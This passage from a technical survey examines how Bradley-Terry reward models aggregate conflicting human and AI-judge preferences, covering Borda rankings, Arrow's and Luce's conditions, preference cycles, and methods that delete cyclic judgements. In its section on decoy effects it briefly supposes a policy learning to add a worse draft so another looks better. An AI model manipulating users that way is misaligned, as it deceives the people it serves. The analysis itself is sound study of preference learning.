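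The arithmetic predicts this result. GPT-4 wrote three of the four answers in each set but won only 70% of the choices, so its answers should score about 0.25 lower than the fourth. If it had won 80% with the same sets, the order would have been right. The experiment confirms that a neural network makes the predicted error. It doesn't show how often the error occurs in real preference data, because the researchers built the two types of annotator into the simulation and chose the three-to-one mix.

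Two other training methods fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning, which aims to reproduce the variety of people's preferences, scores a response by the log of its probability under the policy. If 60% of people prefer one type of response and 40% prefer the other, inclusive learning makes each popular response 1.5 times as probable as each unpopular one. With ten responses of each type, the policy produces the popular type 60% of the time, as intended, but with ten popular responses and a hundred unpopular ones, it produces the popular type only 13% of the time. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) has a similar flaw. DPO avoids it by dividing each response's probability by its probability under the reference policy, because rewordings of an answer split the probability there too. Xu and colleagues expect inclusive learning and SLiC to favour long answers, because long answers can be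 worded in more ways, but they did not test this.

### Changing the third response shown to an AI judge

AI judges often replace human annotators, and it is easy to change which responses they compare. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) used two Llama 3 models as judges on UltraFeedback, a dataset with several responses to each prompt. They had each judge rank responses A, B and C, then A, B and D, and counted how often the order of A and B reversed. A and B stayed in the same positions in both judging prompts, so a change in position can't explain the reversals.

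| Judge | Third response shown last | Third response shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

The larger model reversed its ranking of A and B less often, and both models reversed it more often when the changed response came first. This may be because a language model processes text from left to right, so a response placed before A and B can affect how the model processes them, while one placed after them can affect only the final judgement.

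These figures are hard to interpret because Tripathi and colleagues don't report a control. A judge whose answers vary at random would reverse some pairs even if it was given the same three responses twice. Even without that randomness, a trivial edit to C might reverse close decisions as often as replacing C does. The same two judges gave intransitive answers on 10.8% and 7.6% of samples when they compared responses in pairs, so unreliable decisions between similar responses may account for much of both the reversals and the intransitivity. However, counting reversals misses cases in which the third response changes the strength of a preference but not its direction.

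### Two conditions with the same name

"Independence of irrelevant alternatives" refers to two different conditions. Luce's condition, which Xu and colleagues and Seshadri and colleagues use, is about the odds with which people choose from different sets of options. The economist Kenneth Arrow's condition, from voting theory, is about combining many people's rankings into one. It requires the collective order of A and B to depend only on how each person ranks A against B, not on where anyone places C.

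The Bradley-Terry model always satisfies Luce's condition, but a reward model fitted to a population can still violate Arrow's condition. For example, suppose two populations differ only in how the larger group ranks C.

| Share of people | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | A, B, C | A, C, B |
| 40% | B, C, A | B, C, A |

In both populations, the same 60% of people prefer A to B. But Bradley-Terry models fitted separately to each population, with equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, rank A and B in opposite orders. In population 1, B scores 0.31 higher than A, so the model predicts that 58% of people prefer B. In population 2, A scores 0.54 higher than B, so the model predicts that 63% prefer A. The order changes because B's score also depends on its comparisons with C, and B wins all of those in population 1 but only 40% in population 2.

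So a reward model's violation of Arrow's condition is not evidence that people's choices violate Luce's. Bradley-Terry is also not the only method that violates Arrow's condition. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, every method that always produces a collective ranking violates his condition if it respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let a single person decide everything.

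## What does a Bradley-Terry model learn when its assumptions fail?

In population 1 above, 60% of people prefer A to B, but a correctly fitted Bradley-Terry model scores B higher. When no set of scores can reproduce all the preference probabilities, training still finds the scores that minimize log-loss. A short calculation shows what those scores preserve.

### Matching the number of wins

Take one prompt and let each response have any score at all. Write n(i, j) for the number of judgements between responses i and j, and p(i, j) for the share of them that favour i. At the lowest point of the log-loss, a tiny change to any one score leaves the loss the same. This gives one equation for each response i:

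sum over j of n(i, j) × σ(r(i) − r(j)) = sum over j of n(i, j) × p(i, j)

The left-hand side is the expected number of wins for response i under the model, and the right-hand side is the number of comparisons it actually won. The fitted model therefore matches every response's total number of wins, though its predictions for individual pairs may all be wrong.

Suppose annotators compare all pairs equally often. A response with a higher score has a better predicted chance against any opponent, so it must have won more often in total. The model therefore ranks responses by their average probability of winning against the others, which voting theorists call the Borda score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved this for reward models trained on the judgements of people who disagree. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026)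 concludes more broadly that every preference-learning objective contains a rule for making collective decisions, whether or not its designers chose one.

Suppose 55% of people rank three responses A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A.

| Pair | Actual preference | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, so it is the Condorcet winner, and it is also most people's first choice. But the average win rates are 0.55 for A, 0.725 for B and 0.225 for C, so the model ranks B first, with a reward about half a point above A's. Its predicted win rates for all three pairs are wrong by 18 percentage points, and the errors cancel in each response's total wins.

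A developer who wants to avoid answers that many people dislike might well prefer B, since nobody ranks it last and 45% of people rank A last. But it is odd that B overtakes A only because it beats C by a wider margin than A does, when nobody wants C.

With three responses, one that more than two-thirds of people rank first always gets the top score. With n responses, the share has to exceed (n − 1)/n to guarantee this, which is 90% for ten responses. Suppose 89% of people rank A first and B second, and the other 11% rank B first and A last. B's average win rate is then 0.901 and A's is 0.89, so B gets the higher score.

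### The order depends on which pairs annotators compare

Suppose annotators judge A against B w times as often as they judge each of the other two pairs. C wins 45% of its comparisons with A and none with B, so its equation is:

σ(r(C) − r(A)) + σ(r(C) − r(B)) = 0.45

At the point where A and B have equal scores, the two terms are equal too, and each is 0.225. A and B therefore each beat C with a fitted probability of 0.775. A's own equation then becomes:

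0.5w + 0.775 = 0.55w + 0.55

The solution is w = 4.5. If annotators compare A with B more than 4.5 times as often as each of the other pairs, A ranks first. If they compare A with B less often than that, B ranks first, even though their preferences are the same. A also ranks first if annotators compare B with C less than one-eighth as often as each of the other pairs.

In RLHF, the policy usually determines what annotators compare, because it writes the responses. If both responses in a pair are sampled independently from the policy, the same equations rank each response by its chance of beating another sample, counting an identical sample as half a win. In the example, A then ranks first if the policy produces C less than 10% of the time. If a developer improves the policy until it rarely produces C and then collects new comparisons, the reward model could reverse its order of A and B.

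*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that, in general, the training loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the actual and predicted preference probabilities, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. Training therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the actual preferences, with closeness depending on how the pairs were chosen. In the example with equal sampling, giving A and B the same score would remove nearly all the error on that pair but add a larger amount to the error on the other two pairs.

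To check this, they trained small neural networks on synthetic preferences, some that followed the Bradley-Terry form and some that didn't, built so that both kinds had the same closest Bradley-Terry scores. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached those values in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the preferences followed the Bradley-Terry form, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 when they didn't. More data of the same kind brings the model closer to the best Bradley-Terry scores, but it doesn't remove the error that comes from using the wrong form.

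Pukdee and colleagues also describe when the form is right. The odds of choosing one response over another must equal a positive number belonging to the first response divided by a positive number belonging to the second, which is the multiplication rule for odds in another guise. Their more practical condition concerns how the data came about. If someone generates the chosen and the rejected response independently of each other for each prompt, the Bradley-Terry form holds exactly, and the score is:

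r(y) = log(probability of y as the chosen response / probability of y as the rejected response)

Conversely, any preferences of Bradley-Terry form could have come from such a process. For example, a developer might take every chosen response from a strong model and every rejected one from a weak model. Bradley-Terry fits the resulting data perfectly even though nobody expressed a preference, so a good fit is not evidence that the scores reflect what people want.

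Pukdee and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when the chosen response is an edited version of the rejected one, because the two are clearly not independent. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because if a prompt has only one compared pair and people disagree about it at least a little, some gap between the two scores will always match the observed split. Misfit can then arise only because the network has to use the same parameters for every prompt.

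The choice of pairs also affects how well a reward model generalises from limited data. Pukdee and colleagues define a measure called connectivity, which is low when two scoring functions can make nearly the same predictions on the training pairs but disagree about the test responses. For each of four preference datasets, they trained a linear scoring layer on fixed features from Llama 3.1 8B using 10,000 pairs, then tested it on UltraFeedback prompts with labels from another reward model.

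| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Average score gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which had larger score gaps but lower connectivity. UltraFeedback did best, with the largest gaps and the second-highest connectivity. Four datasets are too few to establish much, and a simpler explanation for the two lowest accuracies is that HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF contain many comparisons about safety, while the test used general instructions.

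### Disagreement that the reward model cannot see

The 55% and the 45% in the example have different tastes, but a reward model's only inputs are the prompt and the response. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects judgements but isn't an input to the model. The annotator's identity is the obvious example, but the criterion an annotator had in mind, the day of the week, and a lapse of attention also count. The Borda result applies to all of these.

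They compare the Borda order with the order of expected utility, meaning how much a response is worth to people on average. The two orders agree if the variation around that average is independent across responses and has the same distribution for each, under a mild further condition. They can disagree when a response matters far more to some people than to others. In their example, a chatbot helps students with college applications, and most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 10 points for the other 20%, average utility rises by 1.2 points, but a response that mentions it loses four comparisons in five.

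Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the model's ranking can differ from the ranking by expected utility even when the majority prefers the response with the higher expected utility in every pair, so majority voting does not always explain the difference. In the A, B, C example, suppose the 55% value A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0 points, and the 45% value them at 0, 2 and 1. The averages are 5.5, 1.45 and 0.45, in the same order as the majority preferences, but the model still puts B first.

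The reason is that a Borda score averages, over people, the percentile at which each person ranks a response. A person's top response counts the same whether they love it or only slightly prefer it to the rest. This hurts the low-income students, but it also prevents a small group with extreme preferences from deciding everything. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such a group could be dangerous.

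They tested the theory on a synthetic problem in which each option is a number between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 have a utility equal to their value in every context. Options of 0.8 or more have a utility of double their value in half of the contexts and zero in the rest, so their expected utility still equals their value. The learned scores closely followed the Borda scores. The option at 1.0 has the highest expected utility, but its Borda score is only level with that of the option at 0.45.

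Changing the training objective wouldn't solve the problem. If one person's utilities all became ten times larger, that person would still make the same choice in every comparison, but the order of the responses by expected utility could change. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover this order from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

Borda scoring also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 55% who like A best claim to prefer C to B, the average win rates become 0.55 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.45 for B, and A moves into first place. The lie makes a population like population 1 in the previous section look like population 2. Annotators would need to coordinate and know roughly how others will answer, which is unlikely among contractors but easier to imagine among users who give feedback on a public chatbot.

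Siththaranjan and colleagues ran their test on real data with HH-RLHF, a dataset of chatbot conversations in which annotators judged half of the response pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. A model trained on the combined data doesn't receive the criterion used for each pair, so the criterion is hidden context. The researchers then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful response to a jailbreak prompt (one written to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules) above a safe one.

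| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious score | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The paper proposes distributional models as a remedy. They give each response a range of possible scores instead of one, and a wide range indicates that hidden context affects how people judge the response. The version in the table assigns probabilities to a fixed set of score values. Its cautious score is the 1st percentile of that distribution, so a response that is helpful by one criterion and harmful by the other scores badly. Using the cautious score roughly halved the rate of harmful choices compared with the standard model, but lowered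 accuracy by two points. The improvement came from the cautious score, since the same model did worse than the standard one when it used average scores.

The Borda theorem doesn't strictly apply here because it assumes that annotators compare all pairs equally often and that every response can have any score. The experiment also measured only the reward models' choices and did not train a policy on any of the models.

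A range of scores shows that people disagree about a response, but not which groups hold which preferences. Raheja and Pochhi report that pooled pairwise data can't identify those groups either. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, so describing a population requires the share of people who hold each ranking. Five of those shares are independent, because all six sum to one, but pooled comparisons provide only three preference probabilities. A full ranking from each annotator would provide all five shares. Pairwise comparisons would also be enough if annotators had fixed, consistent preferences, each judged all three pairs, and the data recorded who gave each answer, because one person's three answers amount to a ranking. But rankings show only the order of each group's preferences, not their strength, so they still aren't enough to recover expected utility.

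### Overruling a unanimous preference

So far each response could have any score. A real reward model has to compute scores from features of the text, and this can cause a further kind of failure. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study models that multiply a fixed list of features by learned weights and add up the results. They ask whether such models meet two requirements from voting theory:

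- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one response to another, it must rank higher.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the model is able to produce it, the model must return that ranking.

The A, B, C example violates pairwise majority consistency, since the majorities rank the responses A, B, C and the model ranks them B, A, C. The model satisfies Pareto optimality as long as each response can take any score and annotators with consistent rankings compare all pairs equally often. If everyone prefers X to Y, then anyone who prefers Y to a third response also prefers X to it, so X has the higher average win rate and therefore the higher score. Ge and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry model can violate both requirements when scores are computed from fixed features, and that the same is true of the other convex losses in common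 use, even when every annotator gives a complete ranking.

Their proof uses three responses and a near-copy of each. The following numbers fit their construction.

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| A′ | 1.9 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| B′ | 0.9 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | −0.1 | 0.05 |

Suppose 60% of people rank the responses A, A′, B, B′, C′, C and 40% rank them C′, C, B′, B, A′, A. Weights of 1 and 3 on the two features produce the first ranking, for example, and weights of −1 and 0 produce the second. Everyone prefers C′ to C, but the weights that best fit the whole population, about 0.22 and 0.09, place C′ about 0.02 below C. Most of the comparisons are between responses that differ a lot in feature 1, and the majority's choices in them make that feature's weight positive. C′ has slightly less of feature 1 than C, so the positive weight lowers its score relative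 to C. The unanimous preference has little influence on the weights because C and C′ are so alike that changing the weights barely changes the gap between their scores.

A gap of 0.02 would hardly affect a policy, and the proof relies on the two responses being nearly identical. The features must also stay fixed, as they do when developers train only a final layer on top of a frozen language model, which is the setup in Pukdee and colleagues' experiment. Training the whole network can change the features. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not set out to outperform existing methods.

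They also look for better rules. If training counts only which response the majority prefers in each pair, not the size of the majority, the model satisfies pairwise majority consistency. But with fixed features, no rule that uses only this information can guarantee Pareto optimality. Their solution uses the Copeland score, the number of other responses that a response beats by majority. It fills the ranking from the top, choosing for each position the response with the highest Copeland score that the features allow there, and it never contradicts a unanimous preference. This rule satisfies both requirements. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead sets up a linear program, a system of inequalities on the feature weights. Any solution meets both requirements and also ranks a Condorcet winner first.

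### Why reward models work anyway

Reward models based on Bradley-Terry have been useful in practice despite these failures. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, offer an explanation based on how developers collect data. Usually only one person judges each pair of responses, because a second judgement would double the cost of annotation. If exactly one person judges every pair of responses to a prompt, each observed preference probability is 0 or 1, and a response's average win rate is the share of opponents it beat. Xiao and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the fit satisfies pairwise majority consistency and always ranks a Condorcet winner, a response that beat all the others, first. The fit can still violate Pareto optimality, because three judgements that form a cycle produce three equal scores even though the only judgement of A against B favoured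 A.

The "majority" for each pair in this theorem is a single vote. Suppose three randomly chosen people judge the three pairs in the 55–45 example, one pair each. B always beats C. A beats both B and C 30% of the time, which puts A first. B beats A 45% of the time, which puts B first. In the other 25% of cases, A beats B but loses to C, so the labels form a cycle and all three scores are equal. The fit reflects the labels it receives, but those labels identify the population's Condorcet winner, A, less than a third of the time. If the reward model also treats many similar prompts alike, it effectively averages labels of this kind, and the scores follow the Borda order again.

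When developers have several judgements per pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend taking a majority vote first and training on the result. They prove that the model then ranks responses by Copeland score and, given complete rankings from all annotators, meets all the voting requirements they consider, including Pareto optimality. This result is simpler than Ge and colleagues' because it lets each response have any score. In the example, majority voting would put A first, but it treats a 55–45 split the same as a unanimous preference. It also needs many judgements per pair, because with only three people voting, B would beat A 43% of the time.

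Sun and colleagues offer another defence, discussed in the first section, by arguing that a reward model only needs to get the order right. They call a reward model order-consistent if it is trained to rank responses by their true utilities, and they show that the Bradley-Terry loss isn't the only way to train such a model. Their alternative is an ordinary classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison.

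Sun and colleagues compared the classifiers with Bradley-Terry models in more than 12,000 training runs, which covered 6 language models, 2 datasets, 3 ways of sampling responses, 6 levels of annotation noise, 3 implementations of the reward model, 4 amounts of annotation and 5 random seeds. Some runs paired responses to different prompts. They argue on theoretical grounds that such pairs can be more informative than pairs of responses to the same prompt. They conclude that the classifiers are effective and more flexible than Bradley-Terry models, which is good evidence that the exact form of the loss is not essential.

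But order consistency makes sense only if there is a true order. Adding noise to annotations tests how well a method recovers that order from mistaken judgements, not how it handles people who want different things. In the 55–45 example, the classifier would learn that A wins 55% of its comparisons, B 72.5% and C 22.5%. It would therefore rank B first, as the Bradley-Terry model does, so replacing the loss doesn't change the aggregation rule.

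In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a case where the probabilities themselves matter. Their model reads a description of a robot arm pushing a cube past an object it mustn't touch, and assigns probabilities to 12 possible outcomes. They computed the true probabilities by simulating each push under 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error. They started with a model that already predicted these probabilities well and trained it further on comparisons. In each comparison, a judge saw two possible outcomes and picked the one closer to what had happened in a simulated push. The training used the Bradley-Terry formula, with the model's own probabilities determining the odds.

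Before this training, the model gave 0.8% of its probability to outcomes that never occurred in any of the 80 simulations of a push. Afterwards it gave them between 33% and 43%, depending on the number of comparisons. An outcome that never happens can still win comparisons. If the cube always stops in the target area, "elsewhere on the table" beats "fell off the table" because it is closer to the truth. Shi and colleagues calculated before training that the loss would be lowest with 37.9% of the probability on such outcomes, so more data wouldn't have helped. Training on the same comparisons with a loss that took account of how the judge decided kept that probability below 1%.

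The outcome the model ranked as most likely was the true most likely outcome in about 94% of cases, compared with 95% before, so a user who wanted only the top answer would have noticed almost no difference. But the robot was supposed to carry out a push only if the predicted risk was below a fixed threshold, and the share of pushes it wrongly rejected rose from 1.7% to about 13%. Choosing a new threshold removed most of the harm to decisions, but this required the true probabilities that the comparisons were meant to replace. When Shi and colleagues left out four physically impossible outcomes, about 29 points of misplaced probability remained, but the average harm to decisions became very small.

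When they let the model's own predictions determine most of the pairs, the best-fitting order differed from the Borda order in 107 of 153 situations, as one would expect from the effect of unequal sampling on A and B.

The experiment used one small language model, one simulated task and one artificial judge, and it concerned the frequency of events rather than the quality of responses. A reward model's scores aren't supposed to be frequencies, but a policy trained with a KL penalty turns them into frequencies through the factor exp(r/β). In the 55–45 example with equal sampling, if the reference policy produces all three responses equally often and β = 1, the trained policy produces A 33% of the time, B 55% and C 12%, even though every annotator prefers B to C. Lowering β to 0.1 makes C vanish, but it also nearly eliminates A, the response that most people like best.

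## Should a reward model reproduce cycles and context effects or remove them?

The Bradley-Terry model removes cycles and context effects automatically, so developers only have to decide whether removing them is good when they consider an alternative. One position is that these patterns are errors or biases that a good reward model should leave out. The other is that they are part of what people want, so a model without them misrepresents the annotators' preferences.

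Whether a reward model should reproduce cycles and context effects depends partly on its use. A model meant to predict how people will vote should predict a cycle wherever their votes form one. If its scores are used to train a policy, it also matters whether acting on the cycle would benefit anyone.

### The money pump

The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are irrational goes back to the philosophers Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, who described it in 1955. Imagine someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who currently has C. A trader offers to swap C for B at a price of one cent, then B for A, then A for C, at the same price each time. The person wants every one of these swaps, but ends up with C again and three cents poorer. The argument needs four premises:

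1. The three preferences stay the same throughout.
2. Each preference is strong enough to be worth a cent.
3. The person judges each offer by itself, without thinking about later ones.
4. It is irrational to have preferences that make you pay for something you already had.

The third premise is the easiest to reject. Suppose the person knows that these three offers are coming and no others. They can see that if they accept A, they will then swap it for C. They prefer B to C, so they pay one cent for B and stop there. Philosophers have designed pumps that also work on people who look ahead, but these require further premises.

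The trader can exploit a committee in the same way. If three members hold the rankings from the Condorcet table, two of them will vote for each swap, and after three votes the committee has its original response and less money. All three members are worse off, although each has consistent preferences. The pump is therefore a reason for a group not to make a series of decisions by pairwise majority, rather than evidence that any member is irrational. A developer who replaces a model whenever most people prefer the new one's answers could go from C to B to A and back to C, paying for training each time. The developer can avoid this by choosing models in some other way, while still recognizing that all three majorities exist.

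Decoys can also create a money pump. Suppose someone prefers A to B when only those two are available, but prefers B to A when D, a worse version of B, is also offered. A trader can repeatedly charge this person to swap A for B while D is on offer, then to swap back once D is withdrawn. Near-copies don't allow this, because they split votes without changing anyone's preferences.

### Mistakes, biases and preferences about sets

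A more practical argument for removing cycles is that most are mistakes. In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked AI judges to compare ten responses to each problem in pairs. GPT-4o's choices contained at least one cycle for 64% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark and 38% of the mathematics problems in the MATH benchmark. Removing cycles improved results on several tasks, so Hu and colleagues conclude that most of the cycles were noise.

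That is a reasonable conclusion for problems with right answers. A program either passes its tests or fails them, so a judge of correctness can't have a genuine cyclic preference. If several programs pass, they may be equally good, and arbitrary choices between them easily form cycles.

The percentages look alarming partly because the groups are large. Suppose a judge has a consistent ranking but reverses each pair with a small probability.

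| Pairs reversed at random | Groups of 4 with a cycle | Groups of 10 with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 52% |
| 3% | 9% | 66% |
| 50% (coin flips) | 63% | over 99.9% |

A judge that contradicts itself on only one pair in fifty will therefore produce a cycle in about half of all groups of ten.

Noise is a weaker explanation for cycles that persist as more judgements are collected, such as the one produced by the 40%, 35% and 25% groups in the earlier example. More judgements don't remove vote-splitting between near-copies either, or a decoy effect where one exists.

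The better argument for removing decoy effects is that people wouldn't endorse them if they noticed them. A reward model that reproduced the effect would score a response higher whenever the group also contained a slightly worse version of it, so a policy could learn to write decoys. An assistant that shows several drafts would then be manipulating the user by including a bad one to make another look better. If the assistant shows only one answer, the user never sees the decoy and has no reason to value that answer more. The case for removal is strong either way, although the experiments with pictures and drinks suggest there may be little to remove.

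The same argument applies to some individual cycles. Someone who overlooked the small differences between Tversky's gambles might want to change their choices after seeing all five in a table. The argument doesn't apply to majority cycles, because these can occur even when everyone has considered the options carefully.

Whether a response's score should depend on the rest of the group depends on how the group will be used. If people will see several responses together, it makes sense to penalize duplicates. Suppose a tool suggests two replies to a customer, and 60% of agents want to offer a refund while 40% want to ask for more information. A model that scores each reply separately may rank two versions of the refund first, leaving 40% of agents with nothing they want to send. One reply of each type would suit everyone, so the second refund should score lower when the first is already in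 the group. But if users will see only one reply, a good answer shouldn't lose points because the policy happened to write it twice.

### Whose judgement gets deleted?

*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, the later version of Hu and colleagues' paper, describes a method for removing cycles called Preference Graph Ensemble and Denoising (PGED). It assumes that the true preferences are transitive. The method first merges the judgements of several evaluators into one graph, where each arrow runs from the winner of a comparison to the loser and is weighted by the number of wins. It then looks for the ranking that contradicts arrows with the least total weight, and deletes those arrows.

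Finding the exact best ranking is too slow for large graphs, so PGED builds a ranking greedily. It moves any response with no remaining wins to the bottom and any response with no remaining losses to the top. When neither kind remains, it takes the response whose wins exceed its losses by the most, places it next from the top, and repeats.

With the 40%, 35% and 25% groups, A beats B by 30 percentage points, B beats C by 50, and C beats A by 20. Deleting the preference for C over A breaks the cycle and discards the smallest margin. But the greedy method picks B first, because B's margins add up to +20, against +10 for A and −30 for C. The only preference left is then C over A.

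| Method | Ranking | Majorities it overrules |
|---|---|---|
| Least possible deletion | A, B, C | 60% for C over A |
| PGED's greedy method | B, C, A | 65% for A over B |
| Bradley-Terry, equal sampling | B, A, C | both of these |

The exact method's top response comes last under the greedy method. Any ranking has to overrule at least one majority in a cycle, so this alone isn't a reason to reject PGED. But the cleaned data don't show that a majority was overruled, so a developer who receives only those data can't tell whether an arrow was deleted because an annotator clicked the wrong button or because the greedy approximation overruled 65% of people.

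PGED has a proof that the probability of recovering the true preferences approaches one as the number of evaluators grows. The proof assumes that one true acyclic graph exists and that evaluators randomly reverse its arrows less than half the time. It doesn't apply to the example, because no such graph exists there.

The researchers tested how well PGED chooses responses on five benchmarks, all of which have correct answers except AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Three small judges chose the best of ten responses to each problem. Their average result was 54.9% when their judgements were merged without deleting anything and 57.0% with PGED. The earlier version of the paper also reports 54.9% without deletion but 56.1% with PGED, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

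Other experiments used open-ended prompts. In the earlier version, larger judges ranked 30 language models, and deletion raised the average correlation with AlpacaEval's ranking from 0.71 to 0.73. Models fine-tuned on responses the method chose also scored slightly higher on average than models fine-tuned on random responses or the longest ones, but that comparison didn't include merging without deletion. *ELSPR*, by Yu, Liu and colleagues, applies the same general idea at an earlier stage, removing non-transitive preferences from the data used to train AI judges.

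### Filtering an AI judge during training

*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes cycles while a policy is training. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses and an AI judge compares every pair. Each comparison with a winner adds an arrow to a graph, and a tie adds none. A greedy method like PGED's then finds a ranking and deletes the arrows that contradict it. Each response's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses, and GRPO normalises these rewards within the group as usual.

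In one of their examples, the judge ranks five responses in the order A, B, C, D, E, except that it prefers E to B. That judgement leaves B and C with two wins each and D and E with one each. Deleting it gives rewards of 4, 1, 0, −2 and −3, which separate all five. The method works less well on a three-way cycle, where each response has one win and one loss. Without deletion, all three rewards would be zero. The greedy method arbitrarily puts one response first, and the rewards become 1, 0 and −1. If the responses are equally good, this adds noise.

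Liu, Zhang and colleagues measured how often judges produced cycles when comparing groups of four responses from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The rates ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. A lower rate didn't always mean a better judge. With one prompt, Qwen3-32B produced cycles in 6.7% of groups and agreed with the benchmark's labels on 85.7% of pairs. With a more cautious prompt, it produced cycles in 2.3% of groups, but its accuracy fell to 76.8%. The researchers explain that cautious prompts lead to more ties, and a tie can't be part of a cycle.

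These figures also suggest that most of the judge's mistakes don't produce cycles. If it had made independent errors on 14.3% of pairs, and all prompts were equally hard, about a third of the groups would have contained a cycle, but only 6.7% did. Most of its mistakes must be consistent with one another, as they would be if it always preferred longer answers, and removing cycles can't correct mistakes of that kind.

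For the training experiments, Qwen3-32B judged responses to 1,000 real user queries. The scores below are from Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Each trained model's score is an average of five runs.

| Source of the reward | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.1 | 49.2 |
| Separate rating for each response | 48.4 | 50.2 |
| One ranking of the whole group | 49.4 | 50.8 |
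| Win rate over all pairs | 51.6 | 51.9 |
| Elo ratings | 52.0 | 50.9 |
| Wins minus losses after removing cycles | 52.9 | 52.5 |

The filter should be compared with plain win rates. If a group contains no cycle, the filter deletes nothing, and the two methods give identical rewards after normalisation, provided a tie counts as half a win. Any real improvement over win rates must therefore come from groups with cycles. The difference is 1.3 points for the larger model, just under two standard errors given the variation between runs, and 0.6 points for the smaller one.

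HodgeRank, another of their baselines, gives a better idea of how much luck is involved. It fits scores to all the comparisons by least squares and deletes nothing. When there are no ties, its scores are proportional to wins minus losses, so after normalisation they should produce the same rewards as win rates. Yet HodgeRank reached 52.5 with the larger model, 0.9 points above win rates. How each method handles ties could explain some of that difference, but the difference still makes a gain of 1.3 points less impressive.

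The clearest improvement was in code, where the larger model's score rose from 49.0 with win rates to 53.2 with the filter. Its writing score fell slightly, from 58.8 to 58.3. The smaller model gained 2.1 points in code and 0.6 in writing. These results would fit with cycles being mistakes in tasks where answers can be right or wrong, and reflecting something else, or nothing important, in other tasks.

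They also report that the filtered judge beat a conventional reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, by 52.5 to 50.0 on the smaller model. The same judge's unfiltered win rates already reached 51.9, so most of that gap isn't evidence for removing cycles.

In a simulation with 8 to 12 responses, 85% of the judgements the method deleted were errors, compared with 20% of all judgements. But the simulation starts with a true ranking and adds random errors to it, so every cycle comes from those errors. Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may delete valid preferences when different responses are better on different criteria.

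### What can a benchmark without cycles measure?

Developers also use deletion to build benchmarks for reward models. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected about 94,000 judgements from 1,116 crowdworkers for MR²Bench-Video, a benchmark of 497 questions about videos. The workers compared answers from 19 models in pairs and could declare ties. Yang and colleagues then used PGED to turn the judgements into a ranking for each question, which cut the number of arrows from 57,998 to 45,036.

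That is a reduction of 22%. Removing every cycle never requires deleting more than half of a graph's arrows, because if a ranking contradicts more than half of them, the reverse ranking contradicts fewer than half. Yang and colleagues attribute the cycles to disagreement between annotators, which is not the same as error. Some deletions may involve only two responses, since two people who disagree about one pair create two opposite arrows, and PGED can keep only one.

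The data can't show how many of the deleted judgements were mistakes, because workers judged each pair only about 1.1 times on average. Nineteen models make 171 pairs per question, or about 85,000 pairs in total. A single vote for C over A looks the same whether 60% of people would agree with it or the worker wasn't paying attention.

Deleting cycles from a benchmark makes it unsuitable for testing whether a reward model represents them. Suppose most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but the answer key ranks the responses A, B, C. A model that correctly predicts all three majorities is marked wrong on A versus C, while a model that gives each response a single score can match the key on every pair. If a model that can express cycles does better on such a benchmark, the improvement must have some other cause, such as a better base model or the ability to compare responses directly.

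A fairer test would keep the original judgements, hold some back from training, and measure the log-loss of each model's predicted preference probabilities on the held-back judgements. It wouldn't require several votes on the same pair. Over enough pairs, predicting real cycles would lower a model's log-loss, and predicting false ones would raise it.

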